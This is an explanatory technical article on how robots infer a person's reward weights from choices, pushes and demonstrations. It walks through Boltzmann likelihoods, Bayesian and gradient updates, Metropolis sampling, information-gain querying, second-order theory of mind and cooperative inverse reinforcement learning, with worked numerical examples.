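# How a robot infers a person's values from feedback, and how it models what the person believes about it

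## What the robot estimates, and what second-order theory of mind adds

In reward learning, a robot works out what a person wants from how the person responds to it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer game in which three robot scouts cross dangerous, unmapped ground, with a human player as their commander. The scouts can hurry, stop to examine suspicious devices, survey more of the area or pick up resources, and time spent on one goal leaves less for the others. The commander knows how much each goal matters on this mission, but she sees only what the scouts have uncovered. She cannot steer them, but she can accept or reject the routes they propose.

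Each acceptance or rejection gives the scouts a little evidence about the commander's priorities, and they need a rule for turning that evidence into numbers. They may also gain from tracking what the commander believes they have understood so far, because that belief affects her answers.

### Weights and features

The numbers are value parameters, also called reward weights and written θ, with one weight for each goal. Every route also has features, written f, which are its measured outcomes: how much time it saves, how many resources it collects. A linear value function multiplies each outcome by its weight and adds up the results:

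V(route) = θ · f(route) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄

Suppose each outcome is scored from 0 to 1. A direct route scores 0.9 on time, 0.2 on devices, 0.3 on surveying and 0.1 on resources, while a detour scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. For a hurried commander with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the direct route is worth 0.56 and the detour 0.45. For a commander who mostly wants resources, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the direct route is worth 0.24 and the detour 0.65. The two commanders prefer different routes on the same map only because their weights, θ, differ.

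Only the relative size of the weights matters for such a ranking. Multiplying all four by ten makes every route worth ten times as much but doesn't change which route is best. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) puts this geometrically. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the vector can be restricted to a sphere of radius 1, and a problem with n weights has n − 1 unknowns. Yuan and colleagues instead rule out negative weights and make the four sum to 1, so that a player can read them as percentages. The scouts can therefore learn that the commander is indifferent to resources, but not that she would go out of her way to avoid them. This hardly matters in the game, since all four goals are good things to have. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), in which a simulated robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person, caps the length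 of the vector at 1 and allows both positive and negative weights.

A weighted sum also cannot represent a goal that is missing from the list. Merker and colleagues explicitly assume a set of candidate features, which a designer may write by hand, a learning algorithm may extract or a language model may suggest. If the commander cares about noise and no feature measures it, the scouts will wrongly attribute her rejections to the four goals they have.

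### From an answer to an estimate

People do not pick the better option every time. They misread the map, or the two routes look near enough the same. The usual allowance for this is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option grows with the exponential of its value. If rejecting the direct route means taking the detour, then

P(accept | θ) = exp(β θ·f(direct)) / [exp(β θ·f(direct)) + exp(β θ·f(detour))]

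The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows her error rate approaches zero. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for using this formula. Suppose we know only that the person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. The distribution that assumes nothing more about her, the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann model. A wider margin means a lower β.

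With β set at 10, the direct route is better by 0.11 for the hurried commander, so the exponent is 10 × 0.11 = 1.1. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, she accepts with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. For the commander who wants resources, the direct route is worse by 0.41, and the same calculation gives a probability of a little under 2 per cent.

Each of those two percentages is a likelihood, the probability of the observed answer if a given θ were the true one. The scouts start with a prior, their belief before the answer arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. If the scouts initially consider the two commanders equally likely, an acceptance raises the probability of the hurried one to 98 per cent. A rejection lowers it only to 20 per cent, because even she rejects the direct route one time in four.

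The size of this update depends heavily on β. With β at 1 instead of 10, the same acceptance would have moved the scouts from 50 to 57 per cent. The robot cannot infer β from the answers alone, because β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of θ, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly looks the same as someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning some choices for which the true values are already known. The other option is to fix the size of θ by making the weights sum to 1, so that β alone determines how sharply the person chooses.

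Real weights can take any value in a continuous range, so the scouts face infinitely many possible commanders instead of two. Jeon and colleagues point out that the exact posterior is then often too hard to compute, so robots approximate it or keep only the most probable θ. Because a route's value is linear in θ, its expected value over the scouts' beliefs about θ equals its value at the average θ, so the scouts need only that average to choose a route.

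The same formula covers much more than accepting and rejecting. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching the robot off as choices. For each kind of feedback, the robot needs to know which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option represents. A person who switches the robot off could have left it running, so the robot infers that she prefers it halted to whatever it was about to do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme, with linear weights, for several types of feedback at once. However, the robot often has to guess the options. A rejection means that the rejected behaviour was worse than some alternative, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the wrong alternative can spoil the inference.

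### What the commander thinks the scouts know

The commander answers the scouts' questions about routes, but she also watches how the scouts respond. If they keep offering routes that ignore suspicious devices on a mission where devices matter most, she will notice that they have not understood, and she may choose her next answer to correct them. In *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) criticize the Boltzmann model as researchers usually apply it, because it represents a person's pursuit of the task but not her awareness of anything beyond it, including the learner.

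In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, define its order as the number of times a reasoner can switch mental perspective. "There is a device behind the ridge" is zero-order because it takes no switch. "The commander wants devices examined" is first-order. "The commander believes that the scouts put time first" is second-order because the scouts have to model what she believes about them. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) expresses this for a robot R and an observer O as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]".

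The line between first- and second-order theory of mind is a little blurred in practice. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) discusses a system that estimates whether a child believes a robot is listening. The paper counts this as first-order because the system treats listening as a plain fact about the world. It reserves the term "second-order" for cases where the person sees the robot as having its own goals and intentions.

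The scout game involves three sets of weights: the commander's true weights, the scouts' estimate of them, and the commander's guess at the scouts' estimate. Suppose the true weight on devices is 0.6. After a few rejections the scouts' estimate has risen to 0.5, but their latest routes happened to pass no devices, so the commander guesses that it is still 0.2. A first-order learner tries only to close the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. A second-order learner also estimates the commander's guess of 0.2, and can use that estimate in two different ways.

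Second-order theory of mind can help the scouts interpret the commander's feedback. The commander now rejects a decent route to push the scouts towards devices. If they take the rejection literally, as meaning that the route was bad, they may raise their estimate well past 0.6. If they allow for what she thinks they know, they can recognise that she is correcting a misunderstanding that has mostly gone. Yuan and colleagues build a version of this into their likelihood, which assumes that the commander is more likely to give the answer that would move the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. However, they simplify by treating her as if she knew the scouts' current estimate. Brooks and Szafir found a similar simplification in earlier second-order systems, which they call open-loop. Such a system assumes what the person initially believes and updates this based on what she has seen, without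 checking it against what she does.

The learner can also speak to change what the teacher thinks it believes. If the scouts told the commander in one sentence how they now rank devices, she could avoid spending several rounds teaching them something they already know. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, explain that a learner that picks its remarks only to gain information may repeat itself or bring up something the teacher is not working on. The teacher then concludes that the learner is lost and goes back over material it has mastered. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, gave a card-sorting learner a way to compare its own belief with the belief its teacher seems to attribute to it, and to speak up when the difference is large enough. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided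 Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to learners of continuous reward weights, where teachers can easily lose track of what the learner knows when several of them share the teaching.

A system can do either of these without the other. The learner in Yuan, Zhou and colleagues' *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) extracts extra information from its teacher's choice of examples, while the teacher still wrongly believes she has a simpler pupil. The learner's method depends on knowing what she assumes, but it never corrects her. A robot also doesn't need a second-order model to talk about itself. Merker and colleagues' robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to attend to those, but it bases the message only on its own uncertainty, without considering what the person may already think. Keurulainen and colleagues sketch a system that combines both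 uses, choosing questions partly for the answers they will bring and partly for what they reveal about the system.

Errors in the two uses also have different effects. When a robot misjudges what the person thinks of it and interprets her feedback accordingly, the error directly affects its estimate of θ, and therefore its plans. A poorly chosen remark wastes the person's attention and may confuse her, but it affects the estimate only if it changes how she teaches afterwards.

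### How papers number the levels

These papers number the levels of theory of mind from different starting points. In the 2021 teacher-aware learning paper, level 0 is a naive learner, which treats its data as a random sample and does not model anyone. A teacher who picks examples with that learner in mind is level 1, and a learner that knows she does this is level 2. In the 2022 scout paper, which has the same first author, scouts that simply infer values from acceptances and rejections are already level 1, because the paper treats values as part of someone's mind. Keurulainen and colleagues start with the human, so a person who answers literally is level 1 and everyone else is numbered higher.

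| Work | Learner that takes feedback at face value | Person who models the learner | Learner that models the person's view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (2021) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Yuan and colleagues (2022) | 1 | no number | 2 |
| Keurulainen and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Callaghan and colleagues (2026) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In work at Carnegie Mellon, Callaghan and colleagues compare a learner with zero-order theory of mind (ToM-0) to one with second-order theory of mind (ToM-2). They leave out a first-order learner because it would model what the teacher believes the sorting rule is. The teacher always knows the rule, so this belief is identical to the rule itself, which the ToM-0 learner already estimates. Despite the different numbering, the ToM-0 learner and the level-1 scouts therefore do much the same thing. Both infer what the person has in mind without modeling what she believes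 about them.

### Why the count usually stops at two

In principle, reasoning about what others believe can continue indefinitely. The commander might wonder whether the scouts offered a route because they wanted her verdict or because they wanted to show her something. Keurulainen and colleagues place a person who asks this at a separate, fifth level. The scouts could then allow for her wondering. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues end the regress by assuming a teacher who treats the learner as naive and a learner who knows that she does. Another reason to stop is that beliefs about beliefs take so much computation that Callaghan and colleagues only track them and do not try to plan optimally with them.

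Authors most often justify stopping at the second order by arguing that people do not reason much deeper either. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, reports that Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of recursive reasoning to a large body of data from people playing games and found an average depth of 1.5. It also describes experiments by de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial players of repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation games gained little from going beyond level 2. A robot needs to reason one level deeper than the person it models, so if the person uses first-order reasoning about the robot, the robot needs second-order reasoning.

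This evidence supports stopping at two as a sensible default, and I would not put it more strongly than that.

Most of the evidence on how many steps people reason comes from games between strangers, many of them competitive, whereas teaching is not competitive and does not take place between strangers. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) cites the usual finding of one to three steps but adds that this limit applies to reasoning on the fly in novel situations. A commander who has worked with the same scouts for months may have developed habits with them that a count of reasoning steps does not describe well.

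## Two ways to update the estimate: gradient steps and sampling

With only two possible commanders, the scouts could apply Bayes' rule by hand. When the weights vary continuously, the robot needs to approximate. Some robots keep a single best guess of θ and adjust it slightly after each answer. Others keep many plausible values of θ, which together approximate the posterior.

One answer is enough to compare the two methods in an example where the scouts have only two goals, time and resources. Route A scores 0.8 on time and 0.2 on resources, route B scores 0.2 and 0.8, and the commander prefers A. The feature difference f(A) − f(B) is then (0.6, −0.6). Let β be 2 and let the estimate start at θ = (0.5, 0.5). The routes then have equal estimated value, so the scouts expect either answer with probability one half.

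### A gradient step

A gradient step moves θ in the direction in which the probability of the observed answer rises fastest. The logarithm of that probability is easier to differentiate and rises and falls with it:

log P(A | θ) = β θ·f(A) − log[exp(β θ·f(A)) + exp(β θ·f(B))]

The derivative of the first term is β f(A). The derivative of the second is β times the average of the two routes' features, with each route counted according to its probability. Together they give

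gradient = β [f(A) − (P(A | θ) f(A) + P(B | θ) f(B))]

The bracket holds the features of the route she chose minus the features the scouts expected her to choose. Here the expected features are (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is (0.3, −0.3), and multiplying by β gives a gradient of (0.6, −0.6). The scouts multiply the gradient by the learning rate α and add the result to their estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves to (0.56, 0.44).

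If the commander gives the same answer again, the scouts now expect it with probability 54 per cent, so the next step, to (0.62, 0.38), is a little shorter. The steps never quite stop, because a larger weight on time always makes the choice of A more probable. A robot that kept taking them on this one answer would end at (1, 0), giving resources no weight at all. A small learning rate therefore limits how much the robot concludes from a single answer, as well as slowing it down.

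Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives a condition for a step to help. He states it for the parameters of a robot's control policy, but the algebra holds for reward weights too. If g is the gradient and d is the vector from the current estimate to the true weights, the error shrinks when

α |g|² < 2 d·g

Suppose the true weights are (0.7, 0.3). Then |g|² is 0.72 and d·g is 0.24, so any learning rate below about 0.67 brings the estimate closer to the truth. At 0.67 the estimate lands on (0.9, 0.1), as far from the truth as before but on the other side. Now suppose the true weights are (0.4, 0.6) and the commander picked A by mistake, which at this β she would do 44 per cent of the time. Then d·g is negative, and every step, however small, moves the estimate further from the truth. The gradient learner has to rely on later answers to correct the error.

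A step can also move the estimate outside the range of valid weights. With a learning rate of 1, the same answer would give (1.1, −0.1), which is invalid because the scouts' weights can't be negative. Projected gradient ascent moves the estimate to the nearest valid point after each step, here (1, 0). At a rate of 0.1, the estimate needed no correction because the weight on time rose by as much as the weight on resources fell. If the feature difference had been (0.6, −0.2), the scouts would have expected A with probability 60 per cent, and the step would have produced about (0.548, 0.484). Those weights add up to 1.032, so the projection would have subtracted 0.016 from each. If the rule is instead that the length of θ can't exceed 1, the projection divides any longer vector by its length.

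### Learning from a push

People often correct a robot arm by pushing it, for example by pressing it down when it carries a cup too high above a table. A conventional controller gives way to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pressing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the arm has the wrong weights.

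Their arm first turns the brief push into a complete path. It bends its planned path at the moment of contact and spreads the deformation smoothly over the rest of the motion, which gives a guess at the path the person had in mind. It then updates the weights and plans again:

new θ = θ + α [f(corrected path) − f(planned path)]

This update again uses observed minus expected features, but it uses the planned path's features in place of the true expectation, which would require averaging over every path the arm could take. Suppose the planned path averages 50 centimetres above the table and the corrected path averages 30. The weight on height falls in proportion to the 20-centimetre difference, and the arm replans a lower path. If that path is still too high, the next push and the next update will both be smaller.

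Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the Boltzmann choice model using several approximations. They start from a full belief about θ but keep only the most probable value, because the arm has to respond while it is still moving. They also assume a bell-shaped prior around the initial estimate. The learning rate α then equals the variance of that prior, so a robot that makes small updates is one that started out fairly sure of its weights.

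The researchers tested the arm with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The three tasks were to keep a cup upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. The arm began each task with the wrong weights, and participants tried each task twice with the learning arm and twice with a conventional controller that returned to its original path. With the learning arm, they used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and pushed for less time (F = 75.52), and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour (F = 21.85). An F ratio near 1 would mean no difference, and all three p-values were below 0.0001. Those p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the 116 appears to come from treating the 120 attempts as independent, though only ten people made them.

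The survey results, analyzed by participant, were in the same direction. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and their rating of it as a collaborator rose from 1.80 to 4.80. Participants didn't find the learning arm any easier to predict. One mistakenly thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode".

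The study compared the learning arm with one that could not learn, so it supports learning from pushes in general but does not show that gradient steps work better than other estimators. The experimenters also made the learning problem easy by choosing the desired behaviour, showing it to participants beforehand, and giving the arm only two features, its velocity and the one that needed correcting.

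With more features, the arm can learn the wrong thing from a push. Someone may nudge it by accident, or for a reason that none of its features captures, and the update rule will still shift whichever weights match the change. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that such pushes appear irrelevant because they are a poor way of achieving any objective the robot can represent. Their robot estimates how relevant each correction is and learns less from the less relevant ones. In a user study with a real arm, this reduced unintended learning.

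### Metropolis sampling

To find the posterior for the route example, write w for the weight on time, so that resources get 1 − w. Start with a uniform prior, under which every w between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability that the commander picks A is then

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2 − 2.4w))

which is 0.38 at w = 0.3, 0.50 at w = 0.5 and 0.62 at w = 0.7. Since the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as this curve. Its mean is about 0.59, not far from the 0.56 of the gradient step. But the posterior also carries a warning about how little the scouts have learned. Its standard deviation is 0.27, compared with 0.29 before the answer, and the probability that time matters more than resources has risen only from 50 to 64 per cent.

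A computer can calculate the posterior for one unknown weight on a grid of a hundred values, but with ten unknown weights the same grid would have 10²⁰ points. Metropolis sampling avoids the grid by taking random steps through the possible weights, visiting regions more often where the posterior is higher.

The scouts start at a value such as 0.5. A proposal distribution generates a nearby candidate, for instance by adding a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. If the candidate is 0.7, the ratio of its posterior to that of the current value is 0.62/0.50, or 1.24, and the scouts move to it because they always accept a candidate with a higher posterior. If the candidate is 0.3, the ratio is 0.38/0.50, or about 0.76, so they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and move only if it is below 0.76. When they reject a candidate, they record the current value again. They repeat this thousands of times,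 discard the early values, which depend on the starting point, and treat the rest as draws from the posterior. The average of these draws approaches 0.59.

The rule works because it balances the moves between any two values. In the long run, the samplers should be at 0.3 about 0.76 times as often as at 0.5. They accept every proposed move from 0.3 to 0.5 but only 76 per cent of those in the other direction, so at these frequencies equally many moves go each way and the proportions stay constant. The calculation uses only the ratio of two posterior values, so the samplers never have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1, which is usually the hard part.

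Choosing the width of the proposal distribution involves a trade-off, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes. Large jumps lead to many rejections, and small ones to samples that closely resemble each other. A sampler that moved by 0.01 at a time would accept nearly every candidate, but its random walk would need roughly 2,500 steps to drift a distance of 0.5. Very wide jumps do little harm with one weight and a nearly flat posterior. But if there are ten weights and the answers so far have confined each to a fifth of its range, a candidate drawn blindly from the whole space has about one chance in ten million of landing in the plausible region, so the sampler would record the same point over and over.

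The plain acceptance rule also assumes a symmetric proposal distribution, one that generates 0.7 from 0.5 as often as it generates 0.5 from 0.7. If the distribution isn't symmetric, the robot has to multiply the posterior ratio by the Hastings correction, which is the probability of proposing the reverse move divided by the probability of proposing this one. Suppose the robot proposes the upward move, which has a posterior ratio of 1.24, three times as often as the downward one. The robot should then accept the upward move with probability 1.24/3, or 0.41, instead of always. Without the correction, the samples would overrepresent high weights because the robot proposed them more often.

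Proposals can become asymmetric in a way that is easy to miss. Near the edge of the valid range, a random step will sometimes produce a negative weight. If the robot counts that as a rejection and keeps its current weights, the symmetric rule remains correct. If it instead redraws until the candidate is valid, the proposals near the edge no longer match those in the interior, and the robot needs the correction.

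### Sampling rewards from demonstrations

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this kind of sampling to demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the reward function behind someone's behaviour. The evidence is a list of situations and the action an expert took in each. Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann choice model to each action, but the value of an action includes all later reward if the expert goes on to act optimally.

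Evaluating each candidate reward takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out the best behaviour under that reward before it can tell how well the reward explains the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions and keeps track of the best policy for the current point. A small change in the reward usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, and a few steps of replanning are enough to update it. They proved that with a uniform prior over suitably scaled rewards, the number of sampling steps grows only with the square of the number of states. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier method that returned a single reward function.

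They also argue for reporting the posterior's mean instead of its highest point. Several quite different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the posterior often has several peaks, and the tallest may not be representative. The mean minimises the expected squared error.

Replanning still becomes slow as problems grow. Bajgar and colleagues avoid it by proposing long-run values of actions and calculating the reward from them, which takes much less computation. This also makes the gradient of the posterior easy to compute, and their algorithm, ValueWalk, uses the gradient to generate candidates that are far from the current point but still probable. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw from the posterior. In a small grid world with 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds and ValueWalk 0.20. With 144 states, they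 took 246.43 and 0.77. A version of PolicyWalk with gradient-guided proposals took 18.44 seconds in the larger world, so most of the time saved came from the better proposals and the rest from calculating the reward from action values.

The samples preserve relations between rewards that a single estimate would hide. In the smallest grid world, the demonstrator always heads for a corner where the episode ends, perhaps because the corner is rewarding or perhaps because the demonstrator is avoiding penalties everywhere else. In ValueWalk's samples, the corner has a negative reward only when other squares do too.

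ValueWalk is still much slower than variational inference, which assumes the posterior has a simple shape, such as a bell curve, and adjusts that shape until it fits. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method called AVRIL took one to five minutes. But AVRIL paired its distribution over rewards with a single estimate of the action values, which made it overconfident. In the grid world, it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle. ValueWalk also reached nearly expert performance on the control tasks with fewer demonstrations. A robot with plenty of demonstrations would have less reason to use the slower method.

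### Choosing the next question

So far the person has decided what to show or correct. If the robot asks the questions, it can use its uncertainty to choose them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a system generated pairs of simulated driving trajectories and asked people which they preferred. It reached the right reward faster than systems that didn't choose their questions or couldn't generate new ones.

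In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) draw samples of θ with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which adjusts its proposal distribution as it runs. To speed up sampling, they simplify the likelihood so that all weights that agree with the answer count equally and only those that disagree lose probability. In the route example, a move from 0.5 to 0.3 would then be accepted with probability 0.62 instead of 0.76, and 0.7 would be no more plausible than 0.5. The system then looks for the pair of trajectories that will remove the most probability from the samples, whichever way the person answers. Sampling and searching would keep the person waiting between questions, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate questions in batches. The system then needs more questions, because it can't use the first answers in a batch to choose the rest.

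Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this criterion, called volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. Every θ predicts a fifty-fifty answer to such a question, so the answer halves the probability of every θ. This counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores the original posterior, so the robot learns nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on other, more useful ones. Even those could be nearly impossible to answer. For example, a robot that believes a person's ideal speed lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

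Bıyık and colleagues replace it with information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ, measured in bits:

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty of a person who knows her own θ)

A question with two identical options gives 1 bit minus 1 bit, or 0 bits. A question that splits the samples in half, and that anyone could answer without hesitation, gives 1 bit minus 0, or 1 bit. The formula therefore gives a higher score to questions that are easy for the person, without needing a separate term for easiness.

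In the route example, the question about A and B was worth only about 0.08 bits. The scouts had no idea what the commander would say, but with β at 2 she chooses so erratically that they could learn little from her answer. Asking about more extreme routes, one scoring 1 on time and 0 on resources and the other the reverse, would have raised this to about 0.19 bits.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If the burden of each question, in time or patience, is measured in the same units as information gain, the robot should stop as soon as the best remaining question's burden exceeds its information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking further ahead would not change this decision.

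Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, testing 15 people in driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, volume removal more often produced options that participants couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour based on the weights learned by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the information-gain method's main limitation is its reliance on the choice model being right about what people find easy.

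A posterior also makes it simple to combine different kinds of feedback. In a follow-up, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use demonstrations to set the robot's starting belief and then refine it with questions. A demonstration covers the whole task but is imprecise, while a comparison between two options provides at most one bit but can target whatever the robot is still unsure about. They prove that this order is the most efficient, because questions are more informative once the robot knows what it is unsure about.

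### Particle filters and advice in words

Metropolis sampling has to run again after each new answer. A particle filter instead keeps a fixed set of candidate weights, called particles, and updates the probability of each. The scouts could start with five particles, at w = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a fifth of the probability. When the commander prefers A, they multiply each particle's share by the probability of that answer if that particle's w were correct, then rescale so the shares add up to 100 per cent. The shares become 11, 15, 20, 25 and 29 per cent, and the weighted average is 0.59, which matches the exact posterior mean to two decimal places.

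After many answers, nearly all the probability is on one or two particles, and the rest contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The usual remedy is resampling, in which the robot draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their shares of the probability, so that particles with large shares appear several times and those with small shares drop out. But resampling only copies existing values, so if the true weight is 0.62 and the remaining particles are all at 0.7, it can't produce 0.62. Many filters therefore follow resampling with a few Metropolis steps, which spread the copies out again. Particle filters are still used to learn reward weights. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), for example, keeps its particles on the surface of a sphere and reduces the share of those that disagree with the teacher.

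Unguided proposals rarely find useful candidates when the space of candidates is very large. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) used a language model to guide the proposals. Their artificial players learn unfamiliar video games from play and from a written message by an earlier player. The system samples in much the same way as one that estimates reward weights, but its candidates are complete sets of game rules, including what counts as winning. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets. Each player keeps 20 candidate rule sets, resamples them regularly, and proposes changes to one rule at a time.

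Suppose the message is a warning that yellow squares are deadly. The system prompts a language model with the message and a multiple-choice question about what happens when the player touches yellow. It then averages the model's probabilities with those of the ordinary proposal distribution, so it tries the deadly rule early and often but can still propose the others. When Colas and colleagues removed these guided proposals, performance fell by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.0007). The reduced version still scored 0.030 higher than learning from play alone, because it still used the language model to estimate how likely a person who believed a given set of rules would be to write that message, and treated the result as a likelihood.

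Advice should affect the final belief only through that likelihood, while the proposals should only help the system get there sooner. But proposals based on advice are asymmetric, and the acceptance rule in the paper's main text is the plain ratio of posteriors. Suppose there are four possible rules for yellow, and the ordinary proposal distribution gives each 25 per cent while the language model gives 90 per cent to the deadly one. After averaging the two distributions, the system proposes that rule about four times as often as any other. Without a Hastings correction, a long run would count the rule as four times more probable than the evidence warrants, in effect using the advice twice. The distortion may be smaller for the players, which take only a few Metropolis steps at a time. It would matter most when the advice is wrong, and about 11 per cent of the human messages were wrong in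 some respect.

The same idea could apply to the scouts. A remark such as "forget the clock, check every device" could steer proposals towards high weights on devices, as long as the acceptance rule accounted for the steering.

### What a single estimate leaves out

A single θ is enough if the robot only needs a good plan now, and gradient steps update it with very little computation. Each update takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, so Bajcsy and colleagues could run it while the arm was moving. Keeping only a single θ causes problems later, because the estimate (0.56, 0.44) doesn't show whether it is based on one answer or a hundred.

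Suppose the commander has chosen A over B in 60 of 100 such comparisons. The posterior mean for the weight on time is then about 0.67, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If she now picks B, the mean falls by only about 0.01 because the posterior already reflects a hundred earlier answers. A gradient learner at the same estimate, still using a learning rate of 0.1, moves down by 0.07. Its estimate will keep fluctuating like this however long she teaches it. Lowering the learning rate as answers accumulate largely prevents this, but it also makes the robot slow to adapt if her priorities change. The posterior is also slow to adapt unless its model allows θ to drift. For a robot that works with someone whose wishes shift from day to day, a constant learning rate may be better.

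The result of gradient steps also depends on the order of the evidence. If the commander picks A and then picks B from the same pair, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.56 and then to 0.496. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.504. The posterior mean is exactly 0.5 either way, and the posterior is slightly narrower than at the start because two conflicting answers suggest she cares about both goals to a similar degree.

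The gradient learner's main drawback is that it can't choose questions by information gain. With only one θ, the robot's uncertainty about an answer equals the uncertainty it attributes to the person, so the difference between them, which is the information gain, is zero for every question. The robot could ask at random or follow a fixed list, but it can't tell which questions are useful unless it adds a separate measure of uncertainty.

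Sampling does not protect against a wrong model of the person, because it uses the same likelihood as the gradient method. If that likelihood misdescribes how she chooses, more answers will only narrow the posterior around the wrong weights. The formula used here assumes that she picks A because A is better for her. If she picked it because she thought the scouts were neglecting time, both the gradient and the acceptance ratio need a different likelihood. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues' teacher-aware learner, for instance, adds a term to its gradient to account for why the teacher chose one example over the others.

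## A cooperative game in which the person teaches and the robot expects it

To use a likelihood like that, the robot needs an account of why someone would pass over a better option in order to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives one from a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on θ, which only the person knows. A robot that knows θ earns more for both players, so the person has a reason to teach, though no rule requires it, and the robot has a reason to learn.

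The shared reward also determines how the robot uses what it learns. A robot that watched someone get her morning coffee and copied her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, its objective is always her reward, so it makes the coffee for her. Later papers often call this kind of game an assistance game.

### The components of the game

The game starts with a random state of the world and a random θ. The person sees both, while the robot sees only the state but knows how probable each θ was. In every round the two players see the current state, act, see each other's actions and collect the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot that make office supplies.

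| Component | Symbol | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
| Person's actions | A_H | Make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| Robot's actions | A_R | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| Transition rule | T | New items join the stock |
| Possible value parameters | Θ | Every θ from 0 to 1 |
| Shared reward | R | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
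| Starting distribution | P₀ | Every θ equally likely |
| Discount factor | γ | 1, so later items count in full |

The person acts once, as a demonstration, and then the robot acts once. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she demonstrates as an expert, choosing whatever gives the most reward on her own turn. An expert makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5.

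Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it plans for the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of what she makes by 0.02 and raises the value of what the robot makes by 4.1.

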